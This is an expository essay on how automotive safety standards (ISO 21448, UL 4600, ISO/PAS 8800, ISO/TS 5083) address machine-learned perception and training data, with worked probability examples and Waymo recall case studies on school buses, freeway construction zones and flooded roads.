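4. The team tests the network on the training data, for instance against acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. If it fails, they collect more data or change the training.
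5. The team tests the network again on a database that it has collected and annotated separately.

The separate database is meant to reveal whether a network has learned a coincidence in its training data. Suppose every ambulance in the training data has its blue lights flashing. The network may learn to recognise the lights, pass the test on the training data and then miss a parked ambulance with its lights off. Splitting one database at random into training and test halves would not reveal the problem, because the lights would be flashing in both. A separate database helps only if it differs from the training data in the relevant way, and the team may not know what that is.

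The 2019 text also recommends analysing the process itself for bias, using a method for identifying how each step could go wrong. The analysis covers the diversity of vehicles, drivers, routes, driving conditions, track tests and annotation. For example, annotators who have only seen their own country's ambulances may label a foreign one as a van. The error would then be in the training data, and also in the separate database if the same people annotated both.

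The text leaves the pass/fail criteria to the team. If the team uses one error rate for the whole database, a network can pass while missing most emergency vehicles, because the database contains so few of them.

By 2022 the guidance had become broader. The 2019 annex has two pages on "off-line training", while the 2021 draft has about six on the implications of machine learning in general. The bibliography of the 2022 edition adds works on uncertainty in neural networks and on interpreting what they have learned. One of these is about "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. Interpretation methods can show which parts of an image a network relied on, so engineers might notice that it relies only on an ambulance's lights. They can use this to find coincidences in the training data that the separate database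 shares.

### Representative and diverse data

A developer needs both representative and diverse data, for different purposes. Representative data includes each driving condition about as often as customers will meet it. Diverse data covers rare conditions, usually by including them far more often than they occur in ordinary driving.

Suppose spray from a snowplough appears in 1 of 100,000 camera images, and a component misses obstacles in 1% of those images and in 0.01% of all others. A representative test set of a million images would contain about 10 with spray, and the team would have only a 10% chance of seeing a miss among them. If the team drives behind snowploughs until it has 5,000 such images, it can expect about 50 misses and will easily notice the weakness. But if half the images in a test set show spray, the overall error rate would be about 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate in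 ordinary driving.

The 2019 text of ISO 21448 includes both kinds of collection in its advice on testing perception. Teams collect data continuously in different markets, so that the mix of roads, weather and light matches how people really drive. They also seek out conditions that are rare in normal driving but could affect the sensors. Besides the snowplough, the examples include these:

- driving into, through and out of tunnels, which can affect all types of sensor
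- overtaking a line of trucks whose long shadows cover the passing lane
- driving on nearly empty roads with no car ahead, where the system is more likely to detect vehicles that do not exist
- using cameras from across the expected range of focus, since mass-produced cameras vary

All of this advice concerns test plans. The annex on training addresses coverage and diversity but does not call for extra examples of rare conditions. A team could therefore follow the advice on testing, find that its component fails in long shadows, and still have few examples of long shadows in its training data.

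If a team remedies the problem by training on the test recordings, they are no longer independent evidence. This matters most for the rarest conditions, where there is little data to divide between training and testing. If a team has 12 recordings of ice coming off a truck and trains on eight, it has four left for testing. A component that mishandles one in five such events would still have a 41% chance of passing all four tests.

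For emergency braking, the 2019 text also mentions that the team can choose conditions linked to a higher probability of the relevant accident, such as a rear-end collision, instead of matching real driving. This puts more effort into conditions where people are known to crash. However, accident statistics mostly describe human drivers, who may have no difficulty with a metal bridge that confuses a radar.

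Other proposals separate the two purposes more clearly. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires "sufficient" representation of every operational situation, defined by the type of object and the range of conditions. To evaluate performance in operation, it requires data that contains conditions in the proportions expected in operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly allows training and test data to contain more unusual events than the real environment does, as long as the data is otherwise representative.

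*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes further by linking the amount of data to risk. Its data requirements, written as an adaptation of ISO 26262, call for better representation of higher-risk inputs so that the component makes fewer errors on them. This would counteract frequency-weighted training. But someone must identify an input as high-risk before collecting more of it, so the rule doesn't help with dangers that are still unknown.

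### Data claims under UL 4600

UL expects a safety case to address data integrity and the validation of machine learning, among other topics. UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria, so it does not set a required number of images, a maximum share of wrong labels or an error rate for a component to achieve. The developer has to propose such figures in the safety case and defend them to an assessor.

For example, the trucking company from the sample argument might claim that its perception component recognises loose loads on other vehicles. To support this claim, the company would need to show which loads, distances and weather its data includes, and why these are enough for the route. Ten million images would not be enough if only 20 of them showed a loose load.

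The company also needs evidence that its labels are correct. It could have two people label the same sample independently and examine where they disagree. Agreement would not prove the labels right, because both people might mistake a sheet of ice for part of the roof. Placing objects on a truck at a test track would provide a better check, since the company knows what it put there.

Test data can easily lose its independence. Two images recorded a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a company that trains on one and tests on the other learns very little from the test. It should assign each journey entirely to either training or testing, and preferably do the same with each truck and season. Reusing a test set also makes it less independent, because engineers who change the component after every failure and rerun the same test gradually fit the component to that test.

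*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also calls for up-to-date data. If new objects appear in the environment, the developer should add them to the data and retrain the component. A component retrained to recognise ice may have become worse at recognising tarpaulins, so the developer would have to repeat its tests for other rare objects.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with data in much more detail. It is a Publicly Available Specification, like the first version of ISO 21448, and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle. It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, such as to an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance.

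*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses a component that estimates the charge of a car's battery to show how the standards fit together. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, the elements without AI, and the AI components that are not models. A function with complex sensors, such as a camera that detects pedestrians, would also need ISO 21448.

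Developers first derive safety requirements for the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from several sources, including the vehicle's functional requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses and insufficiencies discovered in operation. The team can then test a learned component against these requirements, even though they cannot describe every object it should recognise.

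The data has its own life cycle, with seven activities: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For ice on trucks, analysts might ask how a gap in the data could make the car follow too closely, and notice that nearly all the recorded trucks have bare roofs. They would then require recordings of trucks with ice, snow and loose covers at various distances, and the team would design the dataset and collect and label the recordings. Verification checks that the dataset meets the written requirements, while validation checks that it suits its purpose. A dataset with 500 icy trucks could meet the requirements and still be unsuitable if all 500 are the same model. Maintenance keeps the dataset useful as trucks and roads change.

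The analysis still depends on someone noticing the bare roofs. But analysts can examine the dataset without driving anywhere, which is an advantage over searching for scenarios. They can count trucks by season and find that winter is missing, even if nobody has thought of ice.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* interprets ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring synthetic edge cases, which developers use to find gaps in the data and the model and to test how well the model generalises. The paper also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for leaving open how to verify and measure what it requires. ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead concentrates on helping each project build its own safety argument.

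Another informative annex covers measures that act on the training itself. The table of contents of ISO's August 2024 draft lists robust learning, data augmentation (making altered copies of existing examples) and ways to handle inputs unlike the training data. Augmentation could turn 12 recordings of falling ice into hundreds with different lighting or backgrounds, but it would not show how a differently shaped sheet of ice breaks up in the air.

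ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers whole automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. It replaced a 2020 technical report and added objectives and requirements. An informative annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation steps.

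It has little immediate effect on existing fleets because it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it appeared in April 2025. ISO marked it for revision that December and also lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

None of these documents sets a minimum performance on rare classes, such as wheelchair users or overturned trucks, or prescribes what a network should minimise during training. A developer can use frequency-weighted training and still conform if it can argue that the resulting risk is acceptable. Under the ISO/PAS 8800 section on designing metrics and thresholds, a developer could commit to detecting 99.9% of wheelchair users, but the developer chooses both the class and the figure.

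The 2022 rule in ISO 21448 sets an indirect limit by not allowing known scenarios to pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The rule applies to wheelchair users only if the manufacturer measures the component's performance on them separately, and a team that never thought of them as a class would have no reason to do so.

### Systems trained end to end

ISO 21448 describes a driving system as a sequence of sensing, planning and acting. Its clause on known scenarios has separate parts for verifying the sensors, the planning algorithm, the actuators and then the integrated system. An end-to-end system replaces much of this sequence with one network that turns sensor data into a path or a steering command, so there may be no list of detected objects to check.

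Suppose an automated car brakes needlessly for a road sign. If its system has separate parts, engineers can look in the log, find that the camera software labelled the sign as a vehicle, and work on that error. In an end-to-end system, they may find only the image and the decision to brake. They can still count how often the car brakes needlessly and compare the count with a validation target, because that requires no knowledge of the system's internals. But it is harder to work out which feature of the sign was the triggering condition, or which other signs might have the same effect.

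Annotation also changes in end-to-end systems. Many of them learn by imitating human drivers, so the "label" on each image is whatever the driver did next. Nobody has to mark pedestrians by hand, which removes one source of error and allows much larger datasets. But the data includes the drivers' bad habits. If most people follow ice-covered trucks too closely, a network that imitates them perfectly will too, and an annotation check will not reveal the problem because the labels accurately record what the drivers did.

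To address the specification problem, Mohseni and colleagues recommend dividing a learned system into smaller algorithms with smaller tasks. This would restore some of the intermediate results that engineers can check. A compromise is to keep the single network but train it to output detected objects as well as a path. Engineers can then check the detected objects, but they also need evidence that the network's driving depends on them.

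Interpretation methods can partly show what a network has learned. In one experiment that Mohseni and colleagues describe, researchers examined a network trained to control a steering wheel and found that it had learned to use lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. This is reassuring for ordinary roads, but gives little indication of how the network would respond to something unusual. Mohseni and colleagues note that designers mainly use such methods to improve networks, not to support a safety assessment.

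Another option is to monitor the network while it drives. One method repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. In a test on a steering network called PilotNet, this took 128 passes per image, which would be 3,840 passes a second for a camera that records 30 images a second. Mohseni and colleagues reduced the computing needed by training a second, "student" network to predict the errors of the first. But the student also learns from data, so a situation missing from the training data could mislead both networks.

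Recent work has begun to adapt the standards' methods to end-to-end driving systems. *UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a safety analysis framework for them based on STPA, the control-loop analysis that Graubohm and colleagues used to find triggering conditions. Analysts can still ask STPA's basic questions about a single network, such as what happens if the command to brake comes too late. But they cannot trace an error from the camera software to the planner to find the cause. They have to examine the training data, the training objective and the structure of the network, which are parts of the development process more than of the car.

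Large language models make the problem harder, because a carmaker may get them from another developer. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and distinguishes upstream assurance, by the company that provides the model, from downstream assurance, in the vehicle. This division makes the data activities in ISO/PAS 8800 difficult to carry out. A carmaker can specify and check the driving data it adds, but may not know what the original training data contained.

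The paper examines how well the methods in the standards address two problems in particular, value alignment and latency. Value alignment concerns whether the model's behaviour matches what people want from it, and ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to it. The suggested methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and robustness tests on a well-defined task, though open-ended driving is hardly well defined. Latency is the time a model takes to respond. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in half a second, so a correct answer can come too late to prevent a crash. The paper concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are currently incomplete for language models in vehicles.

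## Finding unknown scenarios after release

Testing before release does not find every dangerous scenario, so both standards extend the search to vehicles already on the road. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers this search, mainly through topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues.

### Checking the release estimate

Betschinske and colleagues summarise Clause 13 as requiring the manufacturer to define a process for monitoring its vehicles in the field, so that they remain free of unreasonable risk. The process includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

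A team could do this for the earlier example of needless braking. If its estimates were right, the fleet should record about 200 cases of needless braking over 100 million miles, including 20 with a vehicle close behind, 5 that led to a collision and 1 that caused severe harm.

Suppose the braking rate turns out as expected, but a vehicle is close behind in 30% of cases instead of 10%. If the other probabilities are right, the harm rate is three times the estimate. The team can detect this without waiting for three severe injuries. After 10 million miles, it would expect a vehicle close behind in 2 of 20 needless brakings. If it sees 6, the 10% estimate is probably wrong, because a true rate of 10% would produce 6 or more only about 1% of the time.

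The team also has to evaluate individual issues, such as a new kind of sign that makes the car brake. The team needs to know how often cars pass such signs, how hard they brake and who could be hurt. If the risk is unreasonable, the team can first restrict the function, then modify it and repeat the relevant tests.

How well a manufacturer can find unknown scenarios after release depends on what it can observe. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can inspect their recordings. A company that sells cars with emergency braking depends more on what the cars transmit and on complaints from drivers, many of whom will not report a brief, harmless jolt.

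### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 links monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators, which it defines as performance metrics specifically related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) describes this definition as too general. In its version, an indicator consists of a measured value and a threshold, and it belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. When the value breaches the threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to correct the vehicle, the argument or both.

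Leading indicators can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Examples include the number of pedestrians a single sensor misses, the time a car spends too close to the vehicle ahead, and maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. Lagging indicators, such as the collision rate, measure harm or losses that have already happened.

Not every performance measure is a safety indicator. Passengers care about a smooth ride through corners, for example, but it may have little to do with crashes. A safety indicator also needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the car's other sensors. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough if other sensors reliably detect them, but dangerous in a car without such sensors.

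Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, divides the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into three smaller ones: it detects them, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't steer around them. A company could monitor the camera's part in detection like this, with invented numbers:

1. The safety case claims that the camera detects at least 99.9% of nearby pedestrians.
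2. The indicator compares the camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It counts pedestrians whom the lidar tracks but the camera misses, and its threshold is 1 in 1,000.
3. The fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians a week, and the camera usually misses about 80. In the first rainy week of autumn it misses 250. The cars brake for anything the lidar tracks, so nobody is hurt, but the claim is false.
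4. Engineers look at the 250 images and find that 170 show people in yellow raincoats. The company lowers the cars' speed in rain, collects more images of raincoats, and retrains and retests the camera software. It also revises its argument about the training data, which may lack other kinds of clothing too.

The company should wait for more rain before it considers the problem solved, because in a dry week the count would return to about 80 even if the new software were no better.

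An indicator like this can reveal a scenario that nobody has listed, because it counts misses regardless of what the pedestrian is wearing. But it does not count pedestrians whom the lidar also misses. The indicator can also hide a failure that affects few people. If 1 in 10,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, the camera could miss all ten each week and raise the count only from 80 to 90, which is still below the threshold of 100.

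Lagging indicators take longer to interpret. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the fleet has exceeded this budget, since it may be the one the company allowed for. Four incidents over that distance would be much stronger evidence, because a fleet exactly on budget has only a 2% chance of four or more, but the company would have this evidence only after harm had occurred four times.

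### What a fleet can reveal

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, wrote that Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. That is roughly 100 million miles a year. If a car meets a certain condition once per 10 million miles on average, a fleet of this size can expect to meet it ten times a year. A test programme of 1 million miles has about a 90% chance of never meeting it:

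| Average distance between encounters | Chance that 1 million test miles include none | Expected encounters in 100 million fleet miles | Chance that the fleet miles include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 37% | 100 | almost zero |
| 10 million miles | 90% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 million miles | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 billion miles | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A year of fleet driving therefore reveals conditions about 100 times as rare as the test programme can. It still misses most conditions that each occur once per billion miles, and those could make up much of the risk if the distribution of conditions is heavy-tailed.

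A fleet can also encounter a hazardous condition without a hazardous event occurring. If the cars handle nine out of ten encounters well, ten encounters a year will produce one hazardous event on average, and there is a 37% chance of a year with none. When an event does occur, somebody has to notice it, which is difficult if the software has detected no problem.

Mileage can also suggest how many events have gone unnoticed. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because of the fleet's mileage.

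### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, but some then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

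The weakness was therefore unknown even though the scenario was well known. According to Waymo, the features that keep its cars from blocking other vehicles predate the new release, but this behaviour appeared only with it. The release may not explain every case. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the August release, though all nine could have happened after it.

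Waymo's own monitoring found the first event that the company attributes to this fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm was back in. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause. People outside Waymo were also finding violations. NHTSA's investigation began with a media report about one incident. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates that incident to 22 September as well. Cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 19 violations by late November.

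Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall in December, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps in judging the risk, but it would be a lenient threshold for an indicator. A company that tolerated as many violations as human drivers commit could leave a fault in place even after finding a way to fix it.

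The update did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes another on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The immediate cause of the Waymo's violation was the assistant's wrong answer, which a correction to the prediction software could not have prevented.

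In November 2026, NHTSA began a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but someone has to record and report a violation before a citation is issued, and schools were closed for part of that time. The number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be better evidence.

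### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had less success with construction zones on freeways. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

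Road works are an obvious hazard, and Waymo had been driving on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The scenario was known, but Waymo evidently underestimated how badly its cars could handle it. According to the filing, the May events may have happened because the cars did not recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition would solve only the first problem.

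Waymo stopped freeway trips again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, two and a half months after the first event in the filing.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none with collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which came after the corrective actions that followed the May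 incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets and issued a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

The April and May filing also shows that 12 of the 13 events happened on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary. A Poisson calculation treats events as independent, so it will make a fleet's record look more informative than it is. Several weeks without events may only mean that the cars have not met a difficult closure, and one badly placed row of cones can then affect many of them in a night.

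### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as a failure to stop on faster roads after detecting such water. Perception had worked, so the car needed a different response to a danger it had already detected, and more images of floods would not have helped much.

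The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been in the cars for up to four years. Waymo acted much faster than in the other two cases. On the day of the event, it used weather controls and map changes to stop driving at times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. The safety board decided on a recall four days later, after this one event. As of the 6 May filing, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

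The restriction protects people while engineers work on the software, but it doesn't fix the weakness. A burst water main could still flood a road on a dry day, in a place where the cars are allowed to drive.

### Discovery at the public's expense

Schoolchildren and road workers take part in this search for unknown scenarios without having agreed to it. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools during pickup and drop-off until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

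*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This overall record is a good reason not to ban robotaxis in Austin, since a ban could lead to more injuries, but the district had asked for much less. Waymo accepted similar limits for floods and freeways, and a pause during the school run would have prevented the violation on 12 January, which happened at about 7:55 a.m.

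The main argument for learning from public roads is that no test programme can find the rarest events. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that before release, dangerous events in road tests should become almost too rare to measure, and that field feedback then has to fill the inevitable gaps in the training data.

This is convincing for a condition that occurs once per 100 million miles, but not for a stopped school bus, which a company can stage as often as it likes. If a car drives on too early in 1 of 100 encounters, 300 staged encounters have a 95% chance of revealing it. The company would have to vary the traffic and the position of the bus, and repeat the test for each new release that could affect the behaviour, but this would take much less effort than driving millions of miles on the road.

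Keeping a human supervisor in the car for longer would give the public some protection, but Koopman and Osyk (2019) point out in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that supervision can become harder as the system improves. A person who has to intervene once an hour is more likely to stay alert than one who has to intervene once a year. Supervised driving is therefore least reliable for the rare events that remain after ordinary testing.

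Companies can also limit how many cars receive a new release at first. The 12 school-bus citations span about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had run the August release on only 5% of its fleet, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week and taken about 12 weeks on average to receive the first citation. This would have delayed discovery but reduced the number of repeats. At that rate, the expected number of citations in the eight weeks between the first known event and the completed update is about 13 for the full fleet and less than one for 5% of it.

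But improvements, including fixes for other dangerous faults, also reach the public more slowly. A company can avoid part of this delay by releasing updates widely and returning to the previous version when a new fault appears. This might have fixed the school-bus fault within days, since Waymo traced it to a single release in August, but the older software would also have brought back any faults that release had corrected.

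## Whether the standards correct frequency-weighted training or only record it

Recalls and restrictions deal with rare failures after they have appeared on the road. Many of these failures start in training, because frequency-weighted training does little to reduce errors in rare situations. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 correct this problem if they lead developers to reduce these errors or limit the harm they cause. If a developer can describe the errors, accept them and release the vehicle unchanged, the standards merely record the problem.

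### A million training clips

Suppose a developer trains a component on a million short video clips. Most show ordinary driving, some show another vehicle cutting in, and 100 show a load falling off the vehicle ahead. The developer has time for only one of three improvements (the figures are invented):

| Kind of clip | Number of clips | Error rate before and after | Errors avoided | Chance that an error causes harm | Expected harm avoided |
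|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 989,900 | 0.10% → 0.09% | 99 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Cut-ins | 10,000 | 1% → 0.5% | 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Falling loads | 100 | 50% → 5% | 45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The improvement on ordinary driving lowers the average error by 0.000099, and the one on falling loads lowers it by 0.000045. Training that minimises average error therefore gains more than twice as much from improving the response to ordinary driving, which is already right 99.9% of the time, as from improving the response to falling loads, which fails half the time.

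Weighting each error by its chance of causing harm reverses the order, so that the improvement on falling loads counts about 4,500 times as much as the improvement on ordinary driving. The exact weights hardly matter, since falling loads would rank higher even if an error on them were only 2.3 times as likely to cause harm as an error in ordinary driving.

Let *p* be the share of clips of one kind, *e* the error rate on them and *h* the chance that an error causes harm. The expected harm is the sum of *p* · *e* · *h* over all kinds of clip, but frequency-weighted training minimises the sum of *p* · *e*, which leaves out *h*. Frequency belongs in both sums, because a situation that occurs a tenth as often causes a tenth of the harm if everything else is equal.

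In real training, the computer adjusts all the parameters together rather than choosing between three improvements, and one adjustment may help with every kind of clip. A large network may also memorise all 100 falling loads and still fail on the next one. Giving those clips more weight would then achieve little, because the network already makes no errors on them. The developer would need new clips of falling loads, which would also change the average. With 220 such clips instead of 100, cutting the error rate from 50% to 5% would avoid 99 errors, as many as the improvement on ordinary driving.

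A test with the same mix of situations as the training data can have the same blind spot. A random sample of 10,000 clips contains one falling load on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. In such a test, the component would make about 11.4 errors on average before any improvement, and 10.9 if the developer had fixed its handling of falling loads. Chance alone moves the count by three or four, so the overall score is almost useless for judging performance on falling loads. A separate test of 59 falling loads with no mistakes could support an error rate below 5% on them, at 95% confidence. A random sample would need about 590,000 clips to include that many.

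### The case for correction

ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of the screening stage, so a team cannot drop a hazard at that stage for being rare. In terms of the example, the team first considers whether an error could cause harm (*h*) and considers frequency (*p*) later.

Even when the standards take frequency into account, a low average risk is not enough, because the 2022 rule against unreasonable risk to specific road users applies to every known scenario. A very low average therefore cannot make up for a known danger to motorcyclists, though it can in frequency-weighted training. The prompts in UL 4600 also make developers consider some very rare events.

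Both standards also allow tests that focus on rare conditions. In ISO's 2019 text, the methods for evaluating residual risk include corner-case tests, worst-case analysis and "error guessing", in which engineers predict from experience where a system will fail. At release, the reviewers check whether testing covered the triggering conditions the team had identified, however rare.

New tools make such tests easier to produce. *SevDiff* (2026) describes a generator that learns from recorded traffic and produces conflicts with whatever time to collision the user requests. The paper places ISO 21448 in a wider shift towards structured coverage of the scenario space, "including its dangerous tail". It presents this coverage as something the standards require, which overstates ISO 21448, because that standard has no measure of coverage. The generator would help more with cut-ins than with falling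 loads, because a car following a truck can have a long time to collision until part of the load falls off.

The standards affect training most directly through the data. *What's Really Different with AI?* examines the case of a car passing parked vehicles that may hide a pedestrian. Applying ISO 21448, it finds that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and that the car's specification never mentions hidden areas. One remedy is to include such scenes in the training data. The paper turns this into a requirement under ISO/PAS 8800 that the dataset contain labelled occluded areas.

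A requirement like this can correct frequency-weighted training without changing what the network minimises. If the developer in the example collected another 9,900 examples of falling loads, cutting the error rate on them from 50% to 5% would avoid 4,500 errors, compared with 99 for ordinary driving. Ordinary training would then favour the improvement on falling loads. But the requirement in the paper sets no minimum number, so a developer could meet its wording with a few examples.

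Developers can also reduce the harm without retraining. Suppose the car keeps a longer distance from every truck, so that an error on a falling load causes harm in 1 in 100 cases instead of 1 in 10. This reduces the expected harm as much as cutting the error rate from 50% to 5% would. This approach works because trucks are common, so the component has learned to recognise them well.

A second system can have a similar effect. In an example from ISO's 2019 text, an algorithm detects a person on a skateboard, classifies the person as a pedestrian and then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. A braking system with its own sensing and processing mitigates the collision. The first algorithm still can't handle skateboarders, but the second system makes them much safer.

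Selective recording after release can also counteract frequency weighting. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the 2022 edition mentions onboard recorders that capture scenarios in which the system made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver unexpectedly took over or the vehicle brought itself to a safe state. In the example, falling loads make up 0.01% of the clips but 4.4% of the errors before any improvement, so a recorder that kept every error would collect falling-load clips at about 440 times their natural share. Recorders triggered only by the events listed above would miss an error that caused no visible reaction, such as following an icy truck too closely for an hour.

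### The case for recording only

A manufacturer can conform to ISO 21448 without doing most of this. Putze and colleagues find that it has few binding requirements compared with ISO 26262, UL 4600 or the civil aircraft standards, and they describe its objectives as "quite abstract and unspecific". Aircraft developers sort failures into five severity categories, and a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion hours. Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 contains a comparable figure.

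The developer's own limit can therefore decide whether a weakness needs correcting. Suppose a load falls in front of a car once per 10,000 hours, the component fails half the time, and a tenth of those failures cause harm. Falling loads then lead to harm at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A developer whose limit is 10⁻⁵ could document the weakness and release the car, because the rate is half the limit. If the limit were 10⁻⁷, the rate would be 50 times too high, and cutting the component's failure rate to 5% would still leave it five times too high.

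No clause prescribes what a network should minimise in training. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* interprets ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring synthetic edge cases. Even if that reading is correct, a developer who finds a gap by using them still has to decide whether to fill it.

*When and How Severely* (2026) tests a finished driving planner built on a vision-language-action model, a network that combines images and language to choose actions. For each of six scenarios, it measures how much sensor noise the planner can tolerate before its path deviates too far. It then maps the results to clauses of ISO 21448, using the noise limit as a bound on a triggering condition and a cap on severe deviations as an acceptance criterion. The procedure is "post hoc and requires no additional training", so the planner's parameters stay the same.

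A single noise limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them, which, according to the paper, "leaves operational capacity on the table". A company could use this result to argue for using the planner in noisier conditions.

But the same analysis also sorts deviations into six bands of severity, because two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks if one causes mostly slight deviations and the other mostly severe ones. If the company uses this record to keep the planner out of conditions where severe deviations are common, other road users are safer even though nobody has retrained the network.

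### Known and unknown weaknesses

The argument that the standards correct frequency-weighted training is convincing for weaknesses the team has found. Once the team knows that the component fails on half of all falling loads, ISO 21448 requires it to evaluate the risk and either show that the risk is acceptable or change something. Frequency-weighted training has no such step. The standard does not require retraining, which is sensible because a longer following distance may protect people better than a slightly improved network.

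The rule on known scenarios does not apply to a weakness nobody has noticed. The team may have listed the hazard of hitting an object on the road, but it has no particular reason to look at falling loads, so it depends on its search for unknown scenarios. A representative test of 10,000 clips has a 61% chance of containing no falling load that the component gets wrong. If the test does contain one, it will be one of about a dozen errors, and someone has to recognise that it was not just chance.

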